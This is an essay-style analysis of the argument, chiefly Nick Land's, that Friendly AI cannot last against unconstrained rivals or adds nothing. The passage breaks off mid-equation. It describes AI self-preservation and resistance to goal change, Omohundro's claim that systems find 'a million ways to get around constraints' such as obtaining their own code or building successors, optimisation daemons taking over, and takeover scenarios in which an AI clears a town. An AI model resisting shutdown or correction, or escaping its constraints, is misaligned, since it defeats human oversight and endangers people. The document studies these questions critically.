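# Is Friendly AI impossible or not worth pursuing? The argument that constrained AI loses to unconstrained AI

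## Friendly AI and the ideas the argument starts from

Friendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence that reliably acts for human values. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, which also refers to the project of building such a machine. Most criticism of the project concerns its difficulty. A smaller body of criticism, whose main source is the British philosopher Nick Land, holds that the project is either impossible or not worth pursuing. The argument is that if human desires hold an AI back, a rival that optimises only its own intelligence will outcompete it, and if they don't, they seem to add nothing to what the AI would have done anyway.

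### What Friendly AI means

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from the month before, defines it more plainly as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity. Yudkowsky meant the term to cover such systems of any ability, including machines far beyond the human level, because he expected that an AI able to rewrite its own code and add hardware might pass that level quickly.

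He concluded from this that a safeguard will eventually fail if it works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. Designers should also assume that nobody can restrain such an AI by force. Friendly AI in his sense therefore requires concern for humans to be among the goals the AI plans with, rather than relying on containing a dangerous machine. He wrote that if the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost".

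The dilemma depends heavily on the word "constrained". An AI is constrained if human desires limit or direct what it does. This includes an AI that has no barriers around it but whose own goals concern human beings. An unconstrained AI pursues only intelligence optimisation, which means it uses its abilities to increase those same abilities, as an end in itself.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) gives the standard case for Friendly AI. It argues that once an AI is as good as its makers at designing AI, it can improve its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself further, and this cycle may run fast. Cheap computing power may also be plentiful by then, allowing one working program to be copied quickly in very large numbers. A superintelligence with almost any aim would have a use for the resources humans live on. But humans will build their own successors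 and may be able to influence what those successors aim at.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom also considered locking the AI up, but doubted that human intelligence could keep it confined. Even if one team succeeded, they argued, other teams would probably be close behind, some of them less careful, and a race between nations would reward speed over safety. Competition was therefore part of their case for Friendly AI, although it was later used to argue against it.

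Friendly AI also does not require freezing present human opinion into a machine. Muehlhauser and Bostrom observe that if the ancient Greeks had built their values into an all-powerful AI, the result would seem tragic to us now, since the moral progress that ended slavery came later. One remedy they mention is an AI that works out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser. How much of what humans now want such an AI would preserve is an open question, and it arises again whenever someone asks what "human desires" are supposed to constrain.

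### Final goals and instrumental goals

One AI might want as many paperclips as possible, and another might want human flourishing. An AI "wants" something here if it selects the actions it predicts will bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings. Paperclips and flourishing are these AIs' final goals, the things they pursue as ends in themselves.

The paperclip AI needs energy for its factories, computers to plan production, and better reasoning to plan it well. The flourishing AI needs energy for hospitals and homes, computers to work on diseases, and better reasoning to do that work well. Energy, computers and better reasoning are instrumental goals for both AIs, which means each pursues them only as means to something else. An observer who saw only the early stages of their plans might struggle to tell the two apart.

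Yudkowsky called instrumental goals "subgoals" and the ends they serve "supergoals", and described how a subgoal gets its value from a supergoal. In his example, taking a certain action is worth 14.81 points more than not taking it, on an arbitrary scale. An earlier event with an 83% chance of leading to that action inherits a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the action's value later drops to 10.06, the event's value drops to 8.35, because a subgoal has no value of its own. Yudkowsky thought that many of the mistakes in speculation about Friendly AI came from confusing the two kinds of goal.

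The distinction also shows where the disagreement with Land lies. The paperclip AI and the flourishing AI both treat better reasoning as a means to some other goal, while the unconstrained AI pursues it as an end in itself.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that nothing guarantees that an AI clever enough to run the world's factories would notice that paperclips are a silly thing to live for. Many people find the paperclip AI absurd because they assume it would notice. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals are independent, so a mind of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal.

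Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This makes the thesis less surprising, since a search for good plans can run on any goal. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and excellent planning is what makes an agent powerful. Bostrom also did not need to deny that moral truths exist, or even that fully grasping them would move anyone to act, because an AI might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them.

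He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. This last exception is small, but in allowing it he conceded that some goals interfere with the intelligence that serves them. Critics of the thesis discuss at length which other goals might do the same.

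Bostrom holds the weak form of the thesis, that such minds are possible. He noted in a footnote that this does not make it easy to give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans, and he guessed that one devoted to calculating the digits of pi would be easier to build. Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both as impractical theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines.

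The strong form adds that if a designer understood intelligence thoroughly and built a mind from scratch, a mind that effectively pursues a given goal need be no more complicated, and no harder to build, than the goal itself requires. The flourishing AI might still be harder to build than the paperclip AI, because flourishing is harder to specify than a paperclip. But all the extra difficulty would come from the goal, and none from combining it with a powerful intellect.

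Neither form of the orthogonality thesis predicts which minds will come into existence, or which will prevail once several exist. Both concern what a designer with deep understanding could build. Present-day developers lack that understanding; they train large neural networks and then try to find out what they have made. Someone can consistently accept that the paperclip AI and the flourishing AI are both possible, and that neither is needlessly hard to build, and still expect both to lose to an AI that cares only about becoming more intelligent. Defending either form of orthogonality does not refute that expectation, because it is about selection among minds.

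### Convergent instrumental goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the usual explanation for why an AI with the goal of making paperclips would also try to become more intelligent. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Land calls these tendencies Omohundro drives. A more neutral name is convergent instrumental goals, which are means that are useful for almost any final goal.

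Omohundro's argument about self-improvement in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, starts with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. Some of the available actions change the system's own software or hardware. An ordinary action helps once, whereas a faster algorithm or a better way of learning helps with everything the system does afterwards. So a system that can foresee the effects of its actions has a strong reason to improve itself, whatever its goal. It also has a reason to be careful, because a modification that accidentally changed its goals would do damage for just as long.

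Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent this. If they deny the system access to its own code, getting access becomes a problem for it to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it may build a second system to make the improvements, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve that. "There are a million ways to get around constraints," he told the audience. He meant constraints that conflict with what a system is trying to do, and the remark does not apply to a concern for humans that is the system's final goal. Omohundro's own advice was to accept self-improvement and make sure that self-improving systems behave as people want.

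He applied the same reasoning to other means. A chess-playing robot can't win games once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Space, time, matter and free energy help with nearly every project, so nearly every system has a reason to acquire them. A system also has a reason to keep its final goals as they are, and much of the dispute with Land is about this claim.

Omohundro's talk also discusses competition. He considers an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by its own preferences, and others can exploit it. Markets and natural selection select against this kind of irrationality, but only where some competitor is already taking advantage of it. A self-improving AI could look for weaknesses in itself that no rival has yet found. On this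 account, competition pushes agents to pursue their goals more efficiently, but without some further premise it doesn't push them towards one goal over another.

Bostrom restated the idea more cautiously as the instrumental convergence thesis. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns for many reasons without having a drive to do so. His list of convergent goals includes cognitive enhancement, but with qualifications. Gaining intelligence takes time, effort and hardware, and an agent that wants it only as a means will stop once more intelligence isn't worth those resources. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom also wrote that the benefit would be enormous for an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become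 the first superintelligence.

So the paperclip AI and the flourishing AI would both seek more intelligence, and in a close race they might seek a great deal of it. Omohundro and Bostrom leave open whether wanting intelligence as a means ever produces less of it than wanting it as an end. The example of the sea squirt suggests that it sometimes does, though the difference may disappear when the stakes are highest, as in Bostrom's race.

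### The alignment tax

Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct fit what humans intend or value. If a constrained AI does fall behind, the literature calls the shortfall the alignment tax, meaning whatever an aligned AI gives up in capability, money or time compared with the best unaligned alternative. In a 2019 talk quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes two extremes: no tax, which leaves nobody a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and the maximum tax, where aligning a system destroys all its usefulness. The entry's editors expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

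*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax by what the developer loses: worse performance, the effort and expense of development, and delay before release. It also argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a large tax unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them.

Another distinction matters more to the argument against Friendly AI. In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separated the disadvantage of having to give an AI a particular goal from the disadvantage that comes from the goal's content.

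Technical alignment research deals with the effort it takes to give an AI a goal. Directing a powerful AI at any particular goal may be hard, and directing it at something good may be even harder, because goodness is harder to measure than clicks. A developer who wants an AI that aims at flourishing might spend months testing and correcting it while a less scrupulous competitor releases a product.

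Even if all that work took no effort, the content of the goal would still put the flourishing AI at a disadvantage. Suppose the AI has exactly the goal its makers intended, and that goal includes a rule against lying, whatever the lie might gain. Philosophers call such a rule a deontological constraint. The paperclip AI has no such rule and can lie whenever lying helps it. Better engineering would not remove this disadvantage, because the rule is part of what the flourishing AI's makers wanted.

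The two disadvantages need different remedies, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other. Better training methods can reduce the disadvantage of instilling a goal, but only a change in the values or in the terms of the competition can reduce the disadvantage of holding it. Land's argument is strongest when it concerns the content of the goal, because a defender of Friendly AI cannot then reply that engineers will get better.

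### How the debate developed

The worry about competition is as old as the term "Friendly AI". In 2001 Yudkowsky asked whether a project that ignored Friendliness would finish before one that took it seriously, and his answer was mostly no. He predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programming hours that the rest of the AI did, so differences in funding or talent would far outweigh the time saved by skipping it. He made an exception for the case where computing power became so abundant that developers could evolve an AI by brute search instead of designing it. Friendliness would then take most of the remaining effort, and a single project that "cheated" would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive such a race with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

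He predicted these figures from his own theory, without measurements, and they cover only the effort of instilling the goal. His exception also fits current AI development better than his general rule does. Developers now train networks with vast amounts of computing power, which is much closer to directed evolution than to the hand-built architecture he had in mind, though it isn't the same thing.

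Five years later, LaBlogga (2006) argued in the blog post *Planning for Friendly AI is irrelevant* that the first true machine intelligence would quickly surpass humanity and remove any altruistic programming that did not suit it. The post covers competition between AI and humans, but not between AIs. In the comments, Jeffrey Herrlich replied that an AI optimises for whatever goals it has, so the technical task is to make those goals stable under self-improvement and then to choose good ones. LaBlogga partly conceded, saying that AIs might seize human resources if resources were scarce, but that designers would more likely build morality in and the AIs would end up more moral than people.

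Land added the idea of a rival, unconstrained AI to the argument. His blog Xenosystems, which dates from 2013 according to the publisher of the later book *Xenosystems*, became a founding text of the anti-democratic movement known as neoreaction. In his posts on AI, he attacks the orthogonality thesis and claims that a mind that aims to increase its own intelligence will beat one that serves some other goal.

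Jessica Taylor reviewed the book on LessWrong in September 2024, under the name jessicata (2024, *Book review*). By then the blog was defunct, but some readers still recommended it to newcomers. According to Taylor, Land's objection comes from what he calls the Will-to-Think, the drive to reflect and to cultivate oneself, including one's own values. She reports that Land considers the alternative deliberate stupidity and thinks it would probably lose a fight.

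In 2026 the debate returned to LessWrong when a defender of Land reposted and extended his argument. The defender accepted that a paperclip AI is possible but rejected it as a forecast of what people will build. The defender argued that values and intelligence are linked, and that values shift in a particular direction as intelligence grows. Some readers dismissed the post as assertion without argument. Others answered that the orthogonality thesis had only ever been about which minds a designer could build, not which minds would survive in a competitive world. Another complaint was that the defender kept moving from the claim that a superintelligence would not keep human values to the claim that its victory would be good.

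## The dilemma, premise by premise

Land's case against Friendly AI draws on two claims in his blog post *Against Orthogonality*: that all real purposes grow out of convergent instrumental goals, and that a mind devoted to improving itself will beat any other. People who discuss Land often treat these as one claim, but only the second could show that Friendly AI cannot last.

### Land's claim about competition

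Pollack quotes the passage on purposes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land wrote that the Omohundro drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and that nature has never produced a final goal "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". He meant that every end began as a means and then outgrew its function. Love and loyalty, for example, may have begun as traits that helped social animals leave more descendants.

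Pollack, a blogger who thinks that purposes may also come from outside nature, found this plausible as history. But he replied that if nature contains no higher purposes, he is free to choose his own goals, including loving his neighbour. This seems right, since someone who took up chess to impress people can come to care about chess itself, and knowing how the interest began doesn't end it. A goal's origin doesn't determine whether an agent can keep pursuing it, so the claim about origins can't show that Friendly AI is impossible.

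The claim about competition is more threatening. Land wrote that an intelligence which uses its abilities to improve itself will beat one that pursues "any other goals whatsoever". He repeated the claim in a companion post, *More thought*. He argued that an AI seeking only greater intelligence benefits from a feedback loop because it puts each gain towards the next one, while an AI with another goal has to use part of each gain for that goal. Land considered the objection that humanity is doomed if such an AI wins, but dismissed it as fear rather than argument. His prediction about which minds will prevail could be correct even if it turned out badly for humans.

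"Any other goals whatsoever" covers the paperclip AI as well as the flourishing AI, so the claim isn't specifically about human desires. But the paperclip AI also uses itself to improve itself, for the reasons Omohundro gave, so if self-improvement were enough to win, it would be among the winners. The claim separates the two kinds of mind only if the winner pursues intelligence as an end, and if doing so yields more intelligence than pursuing it as a means. Land asserted this without demonstrating it.

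Nick Land's model for it is the capitalist market. In the interview *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê put a version of this model to him. Lê says that competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better means of production instead of consuming them, because those who don't will lose to those who do. Improving the means of production then becomes an end in itself. Lê thinks Bostrom and Omohundro got only part of the way to this idea. They predict that an AI with almost any goal will seek certain means, but they don't add that competition is the best way to develop those means. Land agreed with most of this.

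The market comparison also shows that "constrained" is ambiguous. Lê described politics as "the friendly AI project", because governments try to regulate or subordinate a self-improving process. Land answered that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing". But a government regulates firms from outside, which is more like locking an AI up. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI is more like a firm that nobody is holding back, but whose owners founded it to pay for hospitals. On Land's view it would still lose, because its rivals would buy machinery with the money it spends on hospitals.

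Land was less confident in the interview than in his posts. He said that China had been extremely good at preventing capitalism, and that governments everywhere divert its proceeds to other projects. He called it "in some sense deluded" to be sure that capitalism must prevail because nothing else makes sense. Later he leaned the other way and compared capitalism's future to divine providence in Calvinist theology. If competition among firms can fail to reward the best self-improver for centuries, competition among AIs might too.

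Two other texts leave out the politics and describe a mechanism. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post, imagines several AIs, one of which doesn't make paperclips. Without that overhead, it becomes better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them. The post also compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stay up for a long time but will fall at some small disturbance and never right itself. This is a separate argument, because a single AI could lose its goal without any rivals, and the overhead would matter even if every AI kept its goal perfectly.

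*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong essay from 2026, describes in more detail what the paperclip AI must do to keep its goal while competing:

- learn enough science and strategy to win;
- keep the concept of a paperclip coherent while its understanding of the world changes;
- go on treating paperclips as an end after it discovers that the goal was an accident of its training;
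- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive;
- defend its future against rivals that seek general capability directly.

The essay accepts that an AI could do all this, but predicts that an AI that didn't have to would win a ruthless race.

Some of these burdens fall on every competitor. The unconstrained AI must also learn science, defend itself and keep a concept coherent, since "intelligence" is hardly a clearer target than "paperclip". The essay answers that a paperclip is a loose abstraction at the human scale, and that an AI seeking power deals more directly with what is really there. That may be so, but the essay doesn't estimate how large an advantage this gives. It does say that the argument would be refuted if agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lost, in complex environments, to agents with rigid and narrow targets.

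One reader of the essay offered ants as a counterexample. Ants succeed because they fit their surroundings closely, despite slow evolutionary feedback. Small AIs could copy themselves with almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from one another, and they might beat very intelligent AIs by being fast, numerous and varied. The author replied that ants aren't competing with humans to rule the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This reply works if the contest is over control of everything, but ants are doing well at surviving, and selection favours more intelligence only where it helps.

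### The argument in seven steps

Land's posts supply one half of the dilemma. He argued that constrained minds lose, but not that a Friendly AI which kept up with its rivals would be pointless. Something close to that thought appears among his readers. Some have asked whether, after enough reflection, any difference would remain between an AI that began with human values and one that did not. The two-horned argument is a reconstruction that joins these ideas:

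1. Human desires limit or direct what a Friendly AI does.
2. Either those desires change how the AI improves itself, or they do not.
3. If they do change it, the AI improves itself more slowly than an unconstrained rival.
4. A rival that improves itself faster displaces one that improves itself more slowly.
5. So if human desires change how the AI improves itself, Friendly AI cannot last.
6. If human desires do not change how the AI improves itself, the AI acts as an unconstrained AI would.
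7. So if human desires do not change how the AI improves itself, Friendliness adds nothing.

Steps 3 to 5 make up the first horn, that Friendly AI cannot last, and steps 6 and 7 make up the second, that it adds nothing. Step 1 follows from the meaning of "Friendly", and step 2 is true of any AI. Only steps 3, 4 and 6 are in dispute.

Step 3 infers that human desires slow an AI's self-improvement from the claim that they change it, but they could change it without slowing it down. Human desires might lead an AI to test each modification more carefully before adopting it, which takes time but could also prevent a mistake that would have set the AI back further. Or they might lead it to choose one of two equally promising research programmes.

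Someone defending the argument could replace "change" with "slow" in step 2, so that the question is whether human desires slow the AI's improvement. Step 3, which is doubtful under the original wording, then becomes trivial. But the second horn now has to cover every AI that human desires do not slow, including those that improve themselves by a quite different route from their rivals. It is harder to believe that all of these act just as an unconstrained AI would, so the doubt moves to step 6.

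Step 4 also requires an unconstrained rival that seeks something the Friendly AI needs and is able to take it. A Friendly AI with a long head start might improve a little more slowly than its rival and still stay ahead for as long as the contest lasted. Land's feedback loop doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how fast an AI improves, not where it starts.

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, once influenced by Land, later argued that the unconstrained rival could not exist in the pure form the argument gives it. According to *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019), Negarestani holds that self-enhancement does not come with intelligence by default. He thinks that an AI must be able to model itself and appraise its own values before it can improve itself deliberately, and that these abilities depend on a shared language and a community of reasoners who hold one another to norms. Le thinks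 that Land has a convincing response to each of Negarestani's objections.

Even if Negarestani is right, his objection does little to support Friendly AI. These norms govern reasoning, such as giving reasons and correcting errors, and an AI could follow them fully without caring about human welfare. The community of reasoners could also consist of AIs. At most, his objection shows that the rival in step 3 would be more social than Land supposed.

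### The gap at step 6

The seven steps are logically valid if step 6 is treated as a separate premise. Human desires either change the AI's self-improvement or they don't; the first option leads to displacement and the second to pointlessness. But the second horn is appealing mostly because step 6 seems only to spell out the second option in step 2, when it actually makes a further claim.

To see why, divide what an AI does into two parts: $I$, everything it does to improve itself, and $R$, everything else, including what it does with the results. Let $F$ stand for the Friendly AI and $U$ for the unconstrained one. The second option in step 2 is that human desires leave self-improvement as it would have been without them:

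$$I_F = I_U$$

Step 6 is that the two AIs act alike in every respect:

$$(I_F, R_F) = (I_U, R_U)$$

The first equation doesn't mention $R$, so it cannot establish the second.

Suppose that both AIs need a new data centre, and that two sites are equally cheap and suitable, but one has a town on it. The unconstrained AI has no reason to prefer either site and may clear the town. The Friendly AI builds on the empty site. Both get the same computers on the same day and improve themselves identically, but the people in the town may die if the AI is unconstrained. One such case is enough to show that step 6 doesn't follow from step 2.

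A defender of the argument can repair part of this by pointing out that resources are limited. Suppose each AI has resources $b$, and uses $i$ to improve itself and $r$ for everything else, so that $i + r = b$. An AI that pursues only intelligence uses all its resources to improve itself, so $i_U = b$. If the Friendly AI has the same resources and matches its rival exactly, then $i_F = b$ as well, which leaves $r_F = 0$ and nothing for hospitals. If it uses any resources for hospitals, it no longer matches its rival and the first horn applies.

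This is a much better argument for the second horn than the bare step 6, and it captures what is right in Land's picture of a loop from which nothing leaks. It still doesn't cover the town, because sparing the town required no sacrifice. It also doesn't cover a Friendly AI that waits. The paperclip AI could wait to make any paperclips until it controlled as much of the universe as it could reach, and then turn all of it into paperclips. Until then, it might look exactly like an AI that cared only about intelligence. A Friendly AI could try the same thing. The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use, which implies that a Friendly AI would lose nothing by trying.

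Waiting is harder for a Friendly AI, though. An AI that wants paperclips can put off making them for a million years, but people need food and medicine in the meantime, and a Friendly AI that let everyone die in order to keep pace would have no one left to help. It would have to use at least the resources needed to keep people alive. If the contest never ended, it would have to wait forever to do more. So even with the budget argument, the second horn keeps some force when competition is severe and permanent, but very little when competition is mild or temporary.

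Step 6 also conflicts with step 1, which says that human desires direct what the Friendly AI does. If so, an AI that acts exactly like an unconstrained one can be Friendly only if human desires happen to call for what the unconstrained AI does. That could be true, but then people would get what they wanted from either AI. Making one of them Friendly would have been unnecessary, though people would have little reason to object to the result.

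### What "impossible" can mean

When critics call Friendly AI impossible, they may mean that nobody can build one, that nobody can verify one, that it would reason its way out of caring about humans, or that rivals would displace it. The seven steps concern only the last claim. The other three would apply even if the Friendly AI were the only AI in the world.

Whether anyone can build a Friendly AI depends partly on whether anyone can say what it should do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer accepts that people have a decent sense of what success would look like for today's systems. But he argues that an AI far more intelligent than humans across the board would be difficult to instruct sensibly, setting aside whether it would want to follow the instructions. If he is right, Friendly AI faces a problem even before it has to compete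 with unconstrained AI. However, he argues that the task is difficult, not impossible, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom had already mentioned a possible solution, an AI that works out for itself what people would want if they knew more.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor separates the claim that a certain kind of agent could exist from the claim that such an agent is likely. Much of what people write about the impossibility of Friendly AI is evidence only that it is unlikely. That may still be a serious problem, but effort can make an unlikely outcome likelier, so unlikelihood alone is a poor reason to abandon the project.

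The claim that nobody can verify a Friendly AI is based on a mathematical proof. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, considered a checker that would determine, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm humans. If someone had such a checker, they could take any harmless program and add a harmful routine that runs only once the program has finished. The combined program would do harm if and only if the original finishes, so the checker could also determine whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so no such checker can exist.

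The proof concerns arbitrary programs, but developers don't have to build those, as Melo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Developers could build systems only from parts whose properties they have proved, and could require every system to stop after a limited time. A method that can't settle every case may still settle all the cases someone cares about, just as engineers can certify a bridge without a theory of every possible steel structure.

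Neither result bears on competition. The undecidability proof limits what anyone can know about programs in general. An AI could be Friendly without anyone being able to prove it, and the proof doesn't imply that a Friendly AI would be slower than another kind. The reply from Melo and colleagues shows that developers could build systems they can check, but not that those systems would keep up with systems nobody had checked. Any shortfall would be an alignment tax, and someone would have to measure it.

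An AI might also give up its concern for humans after reflecting on it. Land's will-to-think argument is of this sort, and it could hold for a solitary AI with unlimited time.

The remaining threat to a Friendly AI is displacement by rivals. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) calls the goal of AI alignment "just impossible" on related grounds. Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in 2005 for a single decision-making power strong enough to prevent rivals from arising. The essay denies that any one agent or system of values could define the entire future, or even stay coherent within a limited sphere of influence. Even if nothing could define the entire future, a Friendly AI might still have a lasting place among other powers. The claim about limited spheres would rule that out, but it is hard to limit that claim to human values. If no agent can hold to a system of values for long,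 an AI devoted to intelligence optimisation can't be sure of holding to that goal either.

"Impossible" is too strong a word for the first horn. Even if every step of it is correct, it follows only that a Friendly AI cannot last in circumstances where unconstrained rivals can displace it.

### What "not worth pursuing" can mean

A project may not be worth pursuing if it would have no effect. The second horn of the dilemma is that Friendly AI is such a project, but the case of the town shows that this objection doesn't hold in general.

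A project can also be effective but use more resources than its results justify. To judge whether Friendliness is worthwhile, we have to compare what it achieves with what it uses up. Even if the first horn is true, it doesn't settle this comparison. Suppose a Friendly AI cures most diseases and a rival displaces it a century later. The people it cured would presumably still think it had been worth building. The answer changes if building it diverted effort from something that would have prevented the rival, or if it made the rival win sooner. A critic would have to show one of these things, not just that Friendly AI will lose in the end.

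Another objection is that Friendly AI aims at the wrong values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Michael Dale and Bradford Saad make a version of this objection that doesn't draw on Land. They argue from humanity's moral record that an AI that shared people's preferences might as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They don't think it's obvious what to align AI with instead. They argue that solving the alignment problem requires an answer to evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection shaped some human values in a way that gives people reason to distrust them.

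Land also traces human values to natural selection, but he concludes that only the Omohundro drives are real purposes. Debunking arguments do little to support that conclusion, because if the influence of selection discredits a value, it should discredit the urge to survive and acquire resources at least as much as it discredits kindness. Land can reply that he claimed only that the drives win, not that they are trustworthy, but then his argument again depends on the claim about competition.

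The 2026 essay makes the complaint about values from Land's side. Its author concedes that human values in their present form are fragile, but doubts that all value depends on them. If value means richer understanding, agency and beauty, the author argues, it is far from obvious that only human brains can steer towards it. An AI that displaced humans might produce a great deal of such value, and might produce less if it were tied to human desires.

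Right or wrong, that view is incompatible with the second horn. An AI can do harm by serving the wrong values only if those values affect what it does, so a critic who fears that Friendliness would make the future worse already accepts that it would make a difference.

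## Whether an AI keeps its goals as it becomes more intelligent

A Friendly AI could stop being Friendly even without rivals, if becoming more intelligent led it to examine its goals and abandon its concern for humans. Land believed that this would happen. If it did, the first horn of the dilemma would hold without any competition. This would be worse for Friendly AI than losing to a rival, because a treaty or a long head start might protect it from other AIs but would not stop its own goals from changing.

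### Land's argument that intelligence examines itself

In the post "Stupid Monsters", Land asked whether a superintelligence could devote itself to paperclips. He thought that an advanced intelligence acts on itself, including its will, whenever it thinks, so it would examine what it wants as well as how to get it. In "More thought" he compared this to the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation. He also wrote that a slave is not a full intelligence, so people have to choose which one to build.

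His evidence was that earlier attempts to fix a mind's goals had failed. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, but humans don't make that their aim in life. Moses gave his people a law, but in the long run they didn't keep it.

Yudkowsky cites the same fact about natural selection to show that alignment is hard, and it supports his argument better than Land's. People who use contraception never had the goal of spreading their genes, so they haven't given it up. They had desires for sex, affection and children, which used to spread genes as a side effect, and they still have them. So the example shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, not that a mind drops a goal it already has after thinking about it. Moses is a closer parallel, but "the long run" covers many generations, each of which had to learn the law afresh. It might be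 evidence about an AI that builds successors, but it is much weaker evidence about a single AI that reflects.

An agent can also examine a goal without dropping it. To examine a goal, it needs some standard to judge the goal by. If the paperclip AI judges whether to keep pursuing paperclips by how many paperclips will result, it will decide to continue. If it judges by some other standard, such as whether the goal is interesting, it already cared about something besides paperclips.

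Land's argument is more plausible for minds that are less tidy than this. People have many half-formed standards, and they often reflect by using some to correct others. An AI trained on human writing might be similar. Jessica Taylor drew roughly this distinction in her review of Land's book. She thought he was right that a person's intelligence and will are intertwined, at least over short periods. But she saw no way to rule out an AI that keeps facts and values separate, has already thought a lot, and changes very little when it thinks a bit more.

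### Why an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom argued that an AI would have a reason to resist such changes. An agent that wants paperclips can predict that there will be more of them if its future self wants them too. Nearly any agent therefore has an instrumental reason to preserve its final goals. Bostrom considered this reason more basic than the reason to survive, because a software agent could accept being deleted if a copy with the same goals carried on.

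In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) put the argument as a question: would you accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill your loved ones? He called the argument a cornerstone of the case for Friendly AI, since it implies that a self-improving Friendly AI would do its best to stay Friendly. But he doubted it, because people become much more intelligent as they grow up and don't always keep their childhood goals. He knew of no evidence that goals stop changing above some level of intelligence, and he saw hints that more intelligent people change their goals more readily.

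Growing up is a poor test of Bostrom's argument, though, because he was writing about agents that can foresee a change in their goals and choose whether to make it. A child who wants to drive trains can't foresee how adolescence will change that wish, and couldn't prevent it anyway. Childhood is a better model for an AI in training, when developers are changing it from outside and it may not yet be able to plan.

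Bostrom also allowed exceptions. Some agents have final goals about their own goals, like a person who wants to become more compassionate. And if agents can inspect one another's goals, an agent might benefit from giving itself a goal that makes it a more trustworthy partner or a more frightening enemy. It would then have the same reason to replace its goal that it usually has to keep it.

The larger weakness in Bostrom's argument is that an AI may want to keep its goals without being able to. To stay Friendly, it has to work out which modifications would make it less so, and that may be very difficult if it is a huge trained network that nobody fully understands. Taylor describes one way it could fail. A system that searches through an enormous number of programs for ones that make good predictions may, with enough computing power, find a program that is itself a planner with its own aims.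 That program, which writers on alignment call an optimisation daemon, may use its position to take over. The original system would then lose its goal without having examined it, and this could happen just as easily to an AI devoted to its own intelligence.

### The Gandhi pill

Yudkowsky used a story about Gandhi to illustrate the motive for keeping one's goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to be murdered and can foresee that he would murder them if he took it.

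In "Will-to-Think", Land complained that this story was "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought", and proposed a different pill. It would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values, perhaps radically, in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land thought this was the real choice facing anyone who wants Friendly AI. Someone who refuses the pill trusts their present values more than they trust intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. Land called the desire to take the pill the will-to-think, and wrote that refusing it is "self-destructively contradictory, and actually (historically) unsustainable".

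The alleged contradiction is that anyone who thinks about whether to think has already decided to think. This is true, but considering the pill carefully shows only that someone values thinking to some extent, not above everything else. They can therefore decline the pill without contradicting themselves, as people do when they think hard about a drug that would sharpen their minds and alter their personalities, and decide not to take it.

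"Historically unsustainable" is a claim about competition. Land wrote that once some people have chosen to think and others have chosen not to, what matters is who will win. This part of the argument therefore applies only if there are rivals, and it is only as strong as his claim that the best self-improver beats everyone else.

What Gandhi should do by his own present values depends on the odds. Suppose that he will save 100 lives if he refuses the pill and 1,000 if he takes it and his values survive. If the worst that could happen is that he stops caring and saves nobody, he should take the pill as long as his values have more than a 10% chance of surviving. But if the pill might turn him into someone who kills 10,000 people, then the chance $p$ that his values survive has to satisfy

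$$1000p - 10000(1-p) > 100$$

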